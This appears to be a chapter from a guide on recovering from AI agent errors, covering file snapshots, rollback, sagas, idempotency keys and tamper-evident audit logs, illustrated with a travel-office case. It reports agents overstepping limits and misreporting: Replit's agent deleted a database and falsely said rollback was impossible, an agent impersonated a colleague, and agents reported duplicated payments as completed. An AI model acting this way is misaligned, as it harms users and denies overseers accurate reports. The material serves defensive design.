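When the agent changes a file, YoloFS writes the new contents to a separate store and leaves the original alone. When the agent deletes a file, YoloFS marks it as absent, which hides it from the agent's programs but keeps it on the disk. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files the command created, changed or deleted. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot. YoloFS also keeps the abandoned changes, so the agent can restore them if going back was a mistake.

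At the end of the session, the user reviews the net changes and either commits them to the real files or aborts the session. The agent cannot commit or abort. Nobody can undo the reading of a secret, so YoloFS can ask the user before the agent opens a sensitive file.

Many programmers would use Git to restore what an agent changed, but Git misses files outside the project and files the user has told it to ignore. It also keeps its history in an ordinary folder that the agent can delete. Rolling back the whole disk avoids these problems but may discard the user's unrelated changes.

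Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed the damage and restored the files in eight tasks. In the other three, it accepted the changes as normal, including one where a deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original. The real files were still intact in all three because nobody had committed the changes.

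Those last three would have depended on a user reading the list and objecting, but the tests didn't include that step. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easy to spot. In a large project, the agent might overlook one among hundreds of expected changes.

On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. YoloFS reduced the average number of user interactions from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. Codex succeeded on every task, also with 0.4 interactions, so the reduction depends on which product is used for comparison. These counts exclude the final review, which would take much longer for a day's work than for the tasks tested, each of which was a single operation such as copying a file.

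### When colleagues have kept working

Each YoloFS test began with a fresh folder that nobody else was editing. In an office, colleagues keep working after the agent's mistake, and a careless restoration can destroy that work.

Waghmare and Sufi tested this on prepared text files. In each case an agent edited a file, a second writer sometimes changed it afterwards, and then one of three methods tried to remove the agent's edit. They repeated each case with four variants of the text, and the results were the same every time:

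| Later change by someone else | Put the whole old file back | Restore only if nobody has changed the file since | Three-way merge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Agent's edit removed | Agent's edit removed | Agent's edit removed |
| In another paragraph | Later work erased | Nothing restored, later work kept | Agent's edit removed, later work kept |
| On the same line | Later work erased | Nothing restored, later work kept | Nothing restored, later work kept |

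A three-way merge compares the file before the agent's edit, just after it and as it is now, to separate the agent's changes from later ones. If the two sets of changes are in different places, the program can remove the agent's and keep the rest. If they overlap, it leaves the file alone and a person has to decide.

Databases have the same problem. In one test, the agent created a table and a colleague added a row to it. Deleting the table to undo the agent's change also deleted the colleague's row, but a check against the database's original state would have reported success because the two matched exactly. For a changed value, Waghmare and Sufi used a safer method that restores the old value only if the record still contains what the agent wrote. When someone had changed the record since, the command left the newer value in place.

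Undoing a commit (a saved set of changes) in Git also went wrong in two cases. The documented method is a soft reset, which moves the project's history back but leaves the files as they are. This worked for an ordinary commit. But when the agent's commit had completed a merge of two lines of development, the reset restored the files and lost the markers that show a merge is in progress, so Git would record the next commit as ordinary work and lose the connection between the two lines. And when a colleague had committed after the agent, undoing "the last commit" removed the colleague's commit from the current history and left the agent's in place.

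These were small, deliberately chosen cases, so they can't show how often such failures happen. The later changes also came one at a time, whereas in a live system a colleague might save a change between the program's check and the restoration. The database therefore has to check and restore in a single operation.

### Restoring the agent's memory as well

After a restore, the agent's conversation and the database have to match. If the office restores the Novaks' records but lets the agent continue its old conversation, that conversation still includes a message saying that the two customers are one person, and the agent may go on to refund the "duplicate" booking. If the office resets the conversation but leaves the database alone, the agent will find a merged record, with nothing in the conversation to show that it created the record itself, and may take it as proof that Anna made both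 bookings.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves the conversation and the files in the agent's working folder each time the model makes a decision. When the agent is stuck, it chooses an earlier point and writes a note about what it has learned. The system then restores both the files and the conversation to that point and adds the note.

The researchers tested it on 82 engineering assignments, each with 5 to 12 requirements. After each submission, an automatic checker told the agent which requirement it had failed first. A run ended when the agent had failed the same one five times in a row. With GPT-5.4, the results were:

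| What the agent could go back to | Assignments completed |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing, it had to continue from where it was | 62.2% |
| Files and conversation, with a note | 87.8% |
| Files and conversation, without a note | 51.2% |
| Files only, with a note | 65.9% |
| Conversation only, with a note | 43.9% |

Restoring only the conversation was worse than never going back, likely because the agent then worked from an outdated description of the files. Going back without a note was also harmful, presumably because the agent repeated its mistake.

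The choice of restore point can determine whether an agent finishes its task. In one assignment, agents had to repair a software library and list a set of image files, while leaving six deliberately damaged files unchanged. A command with a wrong setting overwrote those six. An agent that continued from there couldn't recreate them exactly. Another restarted from the beginning 26 times, losing its finished repairs each time, and never met every requirement. The agent with AgentRewind returned to the moment just before the wrong command, so it kept the repairs, recovered the files and completed the task.

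Zhuang and colleagues also took 50 runs that had got stuck and continued each one both with AgentRewind and in the ordinary way. AgentRewind rescued 30% of them, compared with 8% for ordinary continuation. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test they hadn't built, the gain was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%. Both sets of tests have a checker that reports failures, but the travel agent has no checker to tell it that Anna and Adam are different people.

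*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* covers what the note may contain. Its system picks the latest restore point that removes the cause of the failure, to save as much good work as possible. The note then keeps the goal, general facts about the environment, a history of earlier attempts and the reason the last one failed. It leaves out anything about the current state, because the restoration may have made it false. For example, "A shared phone number doesn't prove identity" can stay, but "Adam's seat is cancelled" has to go if the office has restored the seat.

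The researchers tested this method with three models on a household text game, simulated science experiments and general questions that require tools. They compared it with five alternatives, including ordinary agents and agents that only write down lessons. Depending on the model, the method's average success rate was 3.0 to 6.6 percentage points higher than the best alternative's. With one model on the science tasks, an ordinary agent succeeded in 67.9% of runs. Lessons alone raised this to 70.5%, restoration alone to 69.4% and both together to 76.8%.

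Rolling back doesn't always help. An older rollback method in the same comparison did worse than an ordinary agent in seven of the nine combinations of model and test. On the science tasks, it rolled back about three times per run, while the new system did so about once.

Neither system can undo effects outside the state it restores. If the office resets the agent to a point before a refund, the payment company still has the refund on record, but the agent has no memory of it and may pay it again. The note therefore has to list every message and payment sent since the restore point. The harness should compile that list from the outside systems' records.

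### Where to find out what is recoverable

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a live database belonging to the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. According to his posts on X, the agent told him that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said afterwards that the platform kept backups and could restore a project with one click.

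If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have started rebuilding data he still had. An agent can also wrongly indicate that lost data is recoverable, and one agent in the reports from Zhong and colleagues made up recovery steps. A model can write a convincing answer about backups without checking whether any exist.

The list of recovery options should come from the system that holds the copies. The interface can query the database or backup service and show when each copy was made, what it covers and when somebody last tested it. An agent may help search for copies, but a copy may exist even if the agent doesn't find it. After a serious loss, the office should also ask the provider whether it has a copy, and avoid overwriting anything until the provider answers.

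### A recovery in the travel office

Suppose the office hasn't yet written its rule about dates of birth, and the agent is removing duplicates from all forty tours. The run starts at 10:00 with a snapshot of the database. The harness also saves both records before each merge and holds all emails until Lena has checked them.

At 10:20, Lena notices "Anna and Adam Novak" in the list of merges and presses stop. The harness removes eight waiting calls, and the database suspends the agent's account. One refund was in progress, and the payment company confirms it has paid out €480. Restoration can't reverse that payment, so the refund goes on a separate list.

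The database's own history shows 12 merges and one cancelled seat. Lena checks the names and finds that three of the merges joined relatives. The interface then offers two ways back:

| | Whole database as of 10:00 | Saved copies of the three wrong pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong merges undone | 3 | 3 |
| Correct merges lost | 9 | 0 |
| Colleagues' new bookings lost | 17 | 0 |
| Recovery time | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |

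Recovery time here runs from noticing the error until staff can use the affected system again. Work lost is the legitimate work that the restoration removes and somebody has to redo. IT departments set targets for both, called the recovery time objective and the recovery point objective. Restoring the whole database is 20 minutes faster, but staff would then need another 51 minutes to re-enter the lost bookings if each takes three minutes, so Lena chooses the saved copies.

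Meanwhile, her colleague Tomas has edited Anna's merged record. He changed her address, which the merge hadn't touched, so the program keeps his change. He also corrected the passport number, which the merge had overwritten with Adam's. The program can't determine whose number Tomas entered, so it leaves that field for Lena, who asks him. The program then checks that Adam's seat is still free and books it again.

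Lena opens all six restored records and confirms that each customer has the right booking. She makes sure Tomas's new address is still there and checks the nine remaining merges for the same mistake.

The harness starts a new session rather than resuming a saved conversation, because the database is now in a state that never existed during the run, with nine merges kept and three undone. It gives the agent Lena's corrected instruction, the current records, the three pairs it must not merge and the refund it must not repeat.

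More frequent snapshots would reduce the work lost in a full restoration, but the loss also depends on how quickly someone notices the error. Staff have to restore a snapshot taken before the error, so they can lose all the work done in one snapshot interval plus the time taken to notice. At 17 bookings every 20 minutes, hourly snapshots and a 20-minute delay put up to 68 bookings at risk. Snapshots every ten minutes would reduce that to about 26. If nobody notices for three hours, more than 150 bookings are at risk even with ten-minute snapshots, and copies of individual records become much more valuable.

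The office can measure both quantities in a drill. Someone deliberately merges records incorrectly in the test environment, a colleague edits the merged record, and a third person has to find and repair the error without asking the agent what happened.

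## Repairing effects that cannot be taken back

In the recovery above, Lena could restore the Novaks' records but could not recover the €480 refund, because the money had already left the systems the office controls. Restoring records also cannot remove an email from Anna's inbox, take back Adam's passport number from a hotel, or reverse what Anna did after reading the email.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe a test run in a simulated company where an agent needed information from a colleague named Alex Turner. The agent renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported 81 times that it was waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's own state would have left the renamed account in the staff directory.

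Effects that can't be undone call for compensation, a new action that offsets an effect without erasing it. Compensation succeeds only if such an action exists, still works when needed, and is approved by someone with the authority to do so. The people affected also have to accept whatever it can't put right.

| Effect | Offsetting action | What can prevent it | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
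| Wrong refund | Collect the money again | The customer refuses, or the card has expired | The customer has to pay twice for one seat |
| Double charge | Refund one payment | The payment company rejects the refund | The customer went without the money for some days |
| False email | Send a correction | Nobody reads it in time | Whatever the reader did before it arrived |
| Cancelled seat that a colleague has resold | Offer another departure | The other tours are full | The customer may have to change flights or holidays |
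| Passport number sent to the wrong hotel | Ask the hotel to delete it | The hotel doesn't reply | The office can't be sure that no copy exists |

An error is easy to overlook once a refund has balanced the accounts. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, still counts a double charge as an error after the agent has refunded it, because the customer was charged twice.

### Pairing each step with its reversal

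Databases have a standard method for repairing effects that cannot be taken back, called the saga, which Garcia-Molina and Salem introduced in 1987. A saga divides a long job into steps that each take effect immediately, and pairs every step with a compensating step. If step *j* fails, the system runs the compensating steps for all completed steps in reverse order, from step *j* − 1 back to step 1. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts this method to groups of agents.

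Suppose a new customer, Eva Lind, wants a place on the Lisbon tour:

| Step | Action | Compensating step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Booking | Reserve a seat | Release the seat |
| 2. Payment | Charge €480 | Refund €480 |
| 3. Confirmation | Have the hotel confirm a room | Cancel the room |

The first two steps succeed, but the hotel replies that it has no rooms left. Step 3 has changed nothing, so there is nothing to cancel. The system refunds Eva's €480 and then releases her seat. If the refund fails, the system can stop there, and she keeps the seat she paid for while a person deals with the payment. If the system had released the seat first, a failed refund could have left her without the seat or the money.

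The saga leaves some effects behind. Eva has to wait for her refund, and another customer may have given up on the tour because her seat made it look full. The agent could avoid the first problem by asking the hotel before it charges the card, so that Eva isn't charged if the hotel is full. This is another reason to leave the steps that are hardest to offset until last, with the email to the customer after everything else.

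A stricter method, two-phase commit, makes all the systems prepare their changes and then complete them together. Chang and Geng chose sagas because two-phase commit needs more coordination and can leave agents blocked while the outcome is uncertain. The method would also require the hotel and the payment company to take part.

SagaLLM stores the data the agents work on, a log of each operation with its compensating step, and a graph of which operations depend on which. When something fails, the system follows the graph to find what it has to compensate. In the Novak case, the cancellation, the refund and the email all depended on the merge, but the correction for the customer who really was charged twice did not. With such a graph, the office could reverse those three steps and leave the other booking alone.

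But a saga starts compensating when a step fails, and in the Novak case every step succeeded. The interface therefore needs to let Lena mark the merge as wrong and see everything that followed from it. Compensation cannot fully return a job that includes emails to its original state, although Chang and Geng describe the result as a return to that state. The agent can cancel a hotel room on its own, but Lena has to decide what to say to Anna.

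### When a payment service doesn't answer

Compensation also depends on knowing which steps happened. When a refund request times out, the payment company may never have received it, may have paid the refund but its reply was lost, or may still be processing it. Sending the request again is safe only if the first one never arrived, because otherwise the office can pay twice.

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, tested what happens when a service makes a change but its response is lost. When agents simply retried the request, they duplicated the change in 53% of 960 trials. Keeping a local journal of requests barely helped, with duplicates in 52%, because a record of what the agent sent doesn't show whether the service acted on it. The main study used two small open models, so these rates don't reliably indicate how often stronger agents would duplicate changes.

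Li tested nine recent models on six simulated services in 25,930 runs. The six strongest almost always checked with the service before trying again. They duplicated the action in just 0.5% of runs when the service had acted and only its response was missing, but in 56% when the request was still in progress. In those cases, they checked, found no payment, and sent another request just before the original went through.

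An agent can't determine whether to resend a payment by checking alone, however often it checks, because a request still in progress looks exactly like one that never arrived until the original payment appears. If the agent resends in one case, it will also resend in the other. Waiting helps if the service has a known time limit. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a policy that waited two minutes before checking avoided duplicates and completed the task in 99% of runs. When delays varied from 40 seconds to two hours, a policy that waited an hour did so in only 84%.

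A better solution is a request identifier, which programmers call an idempotency key. The agent sends a unique code with the refund request, and if the same code arrives again, the payment company returns the result of the first request instead of issuing another refund. When Li made identifiers available for every action that needed one, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries that reused the original identifier caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without an identifier or had made up a new one for the retry.

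Identifiers prevent duplicate changes only if the service supports them. In UndoBench, three of the twelve test services supported them, and agents that attached identifiers to every change still caused duplicates in 45% of trials. An office should check whether a payment service supports identifiers before it lets an agent make payments.

It should also switch off automatic retries in the software between the agent and the service, unless they reuse an identifier. In Li's tests, 72% of runs without such retries did every action exactly once, compared with 50% of runs with them, because the retries repeated the payment before the model received any sign of a problem.

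For refunds, the harness can follow this procedure:

1. Before sending the request, save the booking, amount, recipient and one identifier for this refund.
2. If the request times out, mark the refund as "unknown" instead of "failed".
3. Ask the payment company what happened to the request with that identifier.
4. If the refund went through, record it and continue. If the company has no record of it, send the same request again with the same identifier.
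5. If the company doesn't support identifiers, wait for its longest stated processing time and check again. If it states no limit, have a person contact the company before anyone pays.

### Stopping a restored agent from paying again

An identifier stops protecting the office if restoring the agent erases it from the agent's memory. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that transfers $500 to Bob and then crashes. The harness restores the agent from a snapshot taken before the transfer. The agent makes the payment again, but the model generates a new identifier, so the bank treats it as a separate transfer and Bob receives $1,000. In the paper's test with a simulated bank, the duplicate payment occurred in all 10 trials where the agent was restored and in none of the 10 where it wasn't.

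Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also bring back used permissions. Suppose a manager approves deleting one customer's data, and the agent receives a single-use code to do it. After the deletion, someone restores the agent to a point before it used the code and tells it to delete a different customer's data. A simulated approval service that checked only whether the code was genuine allowed the second deletion in both attempts, but it rejected the reused code when it kept its own list of used codes.

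ACRFence, the proposed remedy, keeps a log of irreversible actions outside the state that a restoration replaces. After a restoration, a language model compares each new tool call with the log. If the call means the same as an earlier one, the agent gets the recorded result and the action is not repeated. If the recipient or another important detail has changed, ACRFence blocks the call until the run explicitly starts a new branch. It also warns the agent about permissions it has already used.

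Zheng and colleagues had not yet built ACRFence, so their experiments demonstrate the problem but don't test the remedy. The comparison could also block a correct refund. If Anna and Adam both cancel their seats, two refunds of €480 to the same card are correct, but a reviewer that looks only at the amount and recipient could block the second. The travel office's log should therefore include the booking number. Ordinary code can then handle most refunds by creating one identifier per cancelled booking and reusing it after a restoration.

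*Resume Means Resume* (2026) formally specifies what should happen when an agent resumes. The paper tests five agent frameworks against that specification and provides a fix for the software that saves and restores their state.

### Why the same error comes back

Preventing a second payment doesn't correct the mistaken belief that led to the first. Wang and colleagues examined this problem in 95 failed runs from two public collections. The runs came from six multi-agent systems working mostly on research questions and programming. A separate instance of the model Claude read each run in full and filled in 38 fields, including where the error entered, what contradicted it, how the agents responded and which controls could have caught it.

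In the larger collection, the error typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something contradicted the error before the run failed, but an agent acted on that evidence in only 7 of those runs. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and continued anyway. The Novak run has the same pattern, since the two first names were already in the database.

Agents responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by trying again or changing the plan, but no response completely removed the error. Typically, the agents changed their next action without correcting the assumption that had caused the problem. This count makes recovery look worse than it is, because the collection includes only failed runs, and a run with a successful repair would often have succeeded.

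Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agents to an earlier state would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so restored agents would probably have repeated the mistake. An independent reviewer that reads the evidence the agents ignored could have caught the error in 74% of runs. Fixing the task's goal and limits at the start could have done so in 67%, checking the agents' beliefs against the actual systems in 43%, and human review in 33%.

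These percentages are a model's judgements, and nobody reran the tasks with the controls in place. No person systematically checked the records. People had already marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and in 52 of those the model's starting point for the error was within one step of theirs. The study also can't show how well compensation works, because none of the errors had consequences outside the test systems.

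Wang and colleagues compare possible responses only by what each one requires, without measuring which works best. Applied to the travel office, the comparison looks like this:

| Response | When it fits | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retry | The first attempt had no effect, or an identifier makes repeating it harmless | The agent pays twice |
| Replan | The agent has corrected the false belief | It reaches the same wrong result by another route |
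| Rollback | The saved state covers everything the error changed | Emails and payments remain, and the agent may repeat them |
| Compensation | An offsetting action meets the conditions above | The offsetting action fails, or customers reject what remains |
| Escalation | A person has the facts, the authority and the time to decide | The answer comes too late or is wrong |

The office often needs several of these responses. For the Novaks, it has to restore the records, book Adam's seat again and ask Anna about the money. It also has to correct the agent's rule for recognising duplicates, or the next run may repeat the error.

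### Who should know, and when a person takes over

The office can't rely on the agent to report that something needs repair. When agents in Li's tests caused a duplicate, they reported the task as completed in 90% of runs, and in 80% they also listed nothing as uncertain. The interface should therefore compare the agent's report with the payment company's records and show Lena any differences.

She then needs to find everyone who received or relied on the wrong information. *Always-On Agents*, a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), argues that commitments to outsiders must remain traceable to the stored information that authorised them. If the office can trace the cancellation, refund and email back to the false match, it can also find the people each one affected:

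- Adam needs to know about his seat, although the original email went only to Anna.
- Anna received the false email, and the refund went to her card.
- The hotel in Lisbon may have changed its room list.
- Marta, the office manager, has to approve any costs.
- If Adam's passport number reached someone who shouldn't have it, the person responsible for data protection has to decide what the office must report.

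A person should take over when the outcome is still unknown after a check, when an offsetting action has failed, or when repair needs a customer's agreement. A person should also take over if a customer is upset or has already acted on false information, or if private data has reached the wrong person. The agent can collect the facts and draft a message, but it shouldn't keep trying new remedies on a customer.

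Li's tests somewhat support involving people in uncertain cases. When a service offered no way to check what had happened, the strongest models asked an operator in 87% of runs and caused duplicates in 13%. When they could check, they caused duplicates in about 30%, because they trusted checks that couldn't show a request still in progress. The operator was simulated and always knew the truth, so a real employee would probably help less.

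### Correcting the Novak error

The studies above measure duplicate actions and failed runs, not how customers respond to a correction, so the advice here is based on judgement. A correction should start with the fact the reader most needs and identify the earlier message that was wrong. It should then explain what has changed, what hasn't, and what the reader has to do. The cause can follow in one or two sentences. The office has to verify each promise before sending the correction, because a second false message would make things worse.

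Suppose the agent emailed Anna on Tuesday and Lena notices the mistake on Wednesday. Adam's seat is still free, so she books it again and checks both records. Marta agrees to cover reasonable costs. Lena phones Adam and Anna in case they are about to change their plans, then sends them both this email:

> **Subject: Adam's seat on the Lisbon tour is booked. Our email of 6 October was wrong.**
>
> Dear Anna and Adam,
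>
> On Tuesday we told Anna that we had removed a duplicate booking. It wasn't a duplicate. It was Adam's booking, and we cancelled it by mistake.
>
> Adam now has a seat on the same tour again. Anna's booking hasn't changed.
>
> We also refunded €480 to Anna's card for Adam's seat. We will hold the seat until 21 October, and we won't charge the card unless Anna agrees. Please call us at the number on your original booking to arrange the payment.
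>
> If you have changed or cancelled anything because of our email, please tell us before you rebook. We will pay reasonable costs that our mistake caused.
>
> Our automated booking assistant treated you as one person because you share a surname and a phone number. We have separated your records, and the assistant can no longer merge customers whose dates of birth differ.
>
> I'm sorry for the trouble this has caused.
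>
> Lena

The email asks them to call a number they already have, because an unexpected message with a payment link looks like fraud. It also gives them two weeks to pay, so Adam doesn't lose his seat again if Anna is slow to answer.

If a colleague has already sold the seat, Lena can't send this version. She should first ask Marta what the office can offer, such as a place on another departure or help with a different tour, and then phone Adam to find out what would work for him. The email can then confirm what they agreed.

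## Keeping and reading the record of what the agent did

Lena could write to the Novaks the next day because she knew which seat the agent had cancelled, which card it had refunded and what it had told Anna. If nobody notices the error until Adam reaches the airport, the office has to rely on its audit trail.

### What one entry should contain

An entry should describe one action completely enough for somebody who wasn't there. Suppose the agent asked whether Anna and Adam Novak were the same person, and Lena wrongly said yes. The entry for the merge could look like this:

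| Field | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Entry and run | Entry 47 of the run that started on 6 October 2026 at 10:00 |
| Time | Approved 10:13:40, started 10:13:42, finished 10:13:43 |
| User | Lena, signed in with her own account |
| Agent | Booking assistant, version 3.2, with the name and version of its model |
| Instruction | "Remove the duplicates, refund them and let them know." |
| Authority | Approval 12. Rule 4 on merges required it because a date of birth was missing. |
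| Exact call | merge_customers(keep=18852, remove=20417) |
| What the approver saw | [Copy of the request as displayed], with the answer "Same person, go ahead" |
| Result | The database reports success |
| State before | 18852: Anna Novak, with her passport number. 20417: Adam Novak, with his. |
| State after | 18852: Anna Novak, with Adam's passport number. 20417: deleted. |
| Undo | [Restore both records from saved copies], unless someone has changed 18852 since |
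| Agent's explanation | "Both bookings belong to the same customer." |

The states before and after show that Anna's record now has the wrong passport number, which neither the call nor the result reveals. Without the copy of the request, the log would show only "approved by Lena", and nobody could tell whether she had overlooked the different first names or never seen them. If she overlooked them, the office might change who answers such questions, but if she never saw them, it has to change the request.

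*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a similar entry with eight parts: the action the model proposed, the rules that checked it, any human approval, the command that actually ran, its effects, the sources the agent used, the software versions, and any other agent that delegated the work. Recording the proposal and the command separately lets an investigator check whether they differ. The design has no link to an undo path, so an office that adopts it should add one.

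The timing of the harness's log entries also matters. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common log format to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It is a draft with no official standing. For high-risk systems, it requires one entry before any action that changes an outside system, recording the decision to allow the action, and another afterwards, recording the result. If the harness crashes during a refund, the log will contain the first entry but not the second, so staff will know which payment to check.

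A record of an approval is better evidence if the agent's own software didn't write it. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives an invented example in which an agent emails a document to an outside address. The agent's chat interface has logged a confirmation from the user, but the separate server that issues permissions has no approval for that recipient and attachment. The chat log is evidence only that the interface registered a confirmation under the user's account. The email violates the policy in the example.

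### Actions and explanations

The model wrote the explanation in the last row of the entry, whereas the harness, the database and the approval service supplied the other rows. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's reasoning out of the log because it varies between models, it can contain private information, and the model's provider may forbid customers to log it. A short explanation can still be useful. If the agent wrote that two customers shared a phone number, staff know which other merges to check first, though they still have to check them.

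Readers easily confuse the agent's own words with evidence from other sources. In *Hearsay*, a preprint about the logs that harnesses write, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three language models examine records of coding runs and quote the passages they based their answers on. A program then identified who had written each passage. All three models overestimated how much of their evidence came from something other than the agent's own words, by 18, 46 and 55 percentage points. An interface should therefore label the source of every line.

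### How a hash chain works

An entry is useful only if nobody has changed it since. To detect changes, a program can compute a hash, a short code derived from the entry's text. The same text always gives the same hash, and even a small change gives a completely different one. In a hash chain, each entry also contains the hash of the entry before it. Here is a chain of three entries, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

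| Entry | Action | Hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Merge customers 18852 and 20417 | None | a71c |
| 2 | Cancel Adam Novak's seat | a71c | 5e09 |
| 3 | Refund €480 | 5e09 | c3d8 |

1. The program computes a71c from the whole of entry 1.
2. It copies a71c into entry 2 and computes 5e09 from the whole of entry 2, including the copied hash.
3. It copies 5e09 into entry 3 and computes c3d8 in the same way.

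Suppose someone later changes a customer number in entry 1. The hash of entry 1 becomes 0b44, but entry 2 still contains the old hash, a71c, so a check reports a break. The forger can replace a71c with 0b44, but this changes the hash of entry 2, which then no longer matches the one stored in entry 3. To hide the change, the forger has to recompute the hash stored in every later entry.

The chain has two weak points. First, the last entry has no successor, so nothing reveals a change to it. When Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a simulated log of 10,000 entries at ten positions, the chain revealed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, missing only the edit and deletion of the final entry. Second, anyone who controls the whole log can recompute the chain, and the result will pass every check.

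### Signatures and outside anchoring

Digital signatures make recomputing the chain harder. The recorder uses a secret key to sign each entry, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A forger without the secret key can't produce valid signatures for the changed entries. But the protection fails if the agent can read the key, or if the software that holds it writes something false. Sharif makes signatures optional, but recommends that in more demanding settings a component separate from the agent write the log and sign it with its own key.

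Anchoring means giving a recent hash to somebody outside the organisation. If the office later rewrites its log, the new hashes won't match the one that person holds. Bindschaedler and colleagues combine the hashes of every 100 entries in a Merkle tree, which lets an auditor check one entry without seeing the other 99, and publish the combined hash on a public blockchain. The combined hashes revealed the changes to the final entry that the simple chain had missed. Publishing them also let auditors detect forks, in which an operator shows two auditors different versions of the log. Each version looks valid by itself, so an auditor has to compare their version with the published hash to detect the fork.

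The recorder added about 48 microseconds per entry in simulated runs, and each entry took up 512 bytes. At the fees the researchers assumed, publishing the hashes for 100,000 entries would cost about $2.30 on a cheap blockchain network and $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. Anyone who takes over the computer can still rewrite entries made since the last publication, which at one entry per second cover up to 100 seconds of the agent's work.

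According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite is enough for internal audits, and a public blockchain is worthwhile when two organisations haven't agreed on a neutral party. A travel office hardly needs a blockchain. It could email the day's last hash to its accountant every evening. If that hash later matched the log, it would show that the log existed in that form on that evening but, as Brömme (2026) points out in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, not that the log was true.

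### Why an intact log can be incomplete

If the harness never writes an entry for the merge, the hash chain connects the entries on either side of the gap and passes every check. In an experiment Zhao cites, Dai and colleagues had aider, a harness for coding agents, keep a hash chain over its own log, then made it write a false log in 28 runs. In 14 runs it left out one of the model's replies, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain flagged none of the 28 logs, because aider had computed the hashes from entries that were already false.

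A second log, kept outside the harness, revealed all 28. It recorded every message between the harness and the model, every program the harness started and every file it changed. When the two logs were compared, entries found only in the outside log were omissions from the harness's log, and entries found only in the harness's log had been invented or changed.

The result of 28 out of 28 shows the method can work, but it isn't a realistic detection rate, because the researchers had planted the errors and knew what to look for. In a harder test, they fixed the comparison rules before doing 84 new runs with another company's model, then altered 66 of the records in one place each. The comparison found 64 of the 66 alterations, and its check for invented or changed text raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records.

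An earlier test covered more log formats and ran into more problems. The comparison found 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records when it used only the exceptions the researchers had named beforehand. They reduced the 37 to one by adding exceptions after seeing the records. An office will probably need to make similar adjustments when it starts comparing its own logs.

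Records can also be incomplete when nobody is trying to deceive anyone. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, rejects a model's reply if it contains several tool calls, and logs neither the reply nor the rejection. Rejected replies were missing from its records in 19 of 28 runs, either for this reason or for one other. Dai and colleagues also looked for an independently checkable record in 16 agent frameworks and found none, though they used language models to do that review.

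Most offices already have some outside records. The payment company lists refunds, the mail server lists messages, and the database may keep its own history. The travel office can compare these with the agent's log every night. If a refund appears only in the payment company's list, the log is missing an entry. If it appears only in the log, the payment failed or the entry is false.

The agent needs its own account on each of these systems. In another of Zhao's examples, the mail server shows four emails with attachments, but the agent's signed log shows only three. Because people might also use the account, nobody can tell whether the agent sent the fourth.

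| Problem | Hash chain alone | Chain anchored outside | Comparison with outside records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone edits one old entry | Found | Found | Found if the outside records cover it |
| Someone rewrites the whole log | Missed | Found for anchored entries | Found if the outside records cover it |
| The harness leaves out an action | Missed | Missed | Found if the outside records cover it |
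| The harness invents an action | Missed | Missed | Found if the outside records cover it |
| An action leaves no trace in any record | Missed | Missed | Missed |

These differences limit what the office can promise. If Marta wants to tell customers that a person approves every email with an attachment, Zhao's method requires her to name the policy and its version, the emails and period covered, the records that would settle the question, who writes those records, and the rule for deciding. One unapproved email with an attachment disproves the claim if the approval records are complete. To support the claim, she needs an outside record of every such email and an approval for each one. If some approval records are lost and no exception has turned up, the answer is "undecidable", and the office should fix its record-keeping before repeating the claim.

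### The short history a user needs

Lena doesn't need hashes or software versions to check a morning's work. She needs to see what changed, for whom, who allowed it and what she can still undo:

| Time | What changed | Who allowed it | Can we undo it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10:13 | Anna Novak and Adam Novak are now one customer | Lena | Yes, from saved copies |
| 10:14 | Adam Novak's seat on the Lisbon tour is cancelled | Lena | Only while the seat is free |
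| 10:14 | €480 refunded to the card that paid for Adam's seat | Lena | Only with the customer's agreement |
| 10:15 | Email to Anna Novak about a duplicate booking | Lena | No |

The history leaves out searches and other steps that changed nothing, and each row links to the full entry. The names come from the database as it was before the merge. Otherwise the second and third rows would show "Anna Novak", and readers couldn't see the error.

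People tend to check such histories selectively. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* cites interviews in which 17 developers said they oversee agents through spot checks and rules of thumb. Putting the changes that are hardest to undo at the top makes a spot check more likely to include them.

### A better display and false confidence

A clearer display can raise people's confidence without improving their accuracy, as happened in the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, mentioned earlier. Each of the 12 participants judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong. They saw four answers with the ordinary trace, which lists the agent's steps with screenshots, and four with the redesigned display, which links its checklist of requirements and its list of assumptions to the relevant steps. The researchers balanced the order of the displays and tasks, and asked participants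 to spend about five minutes on each answer.

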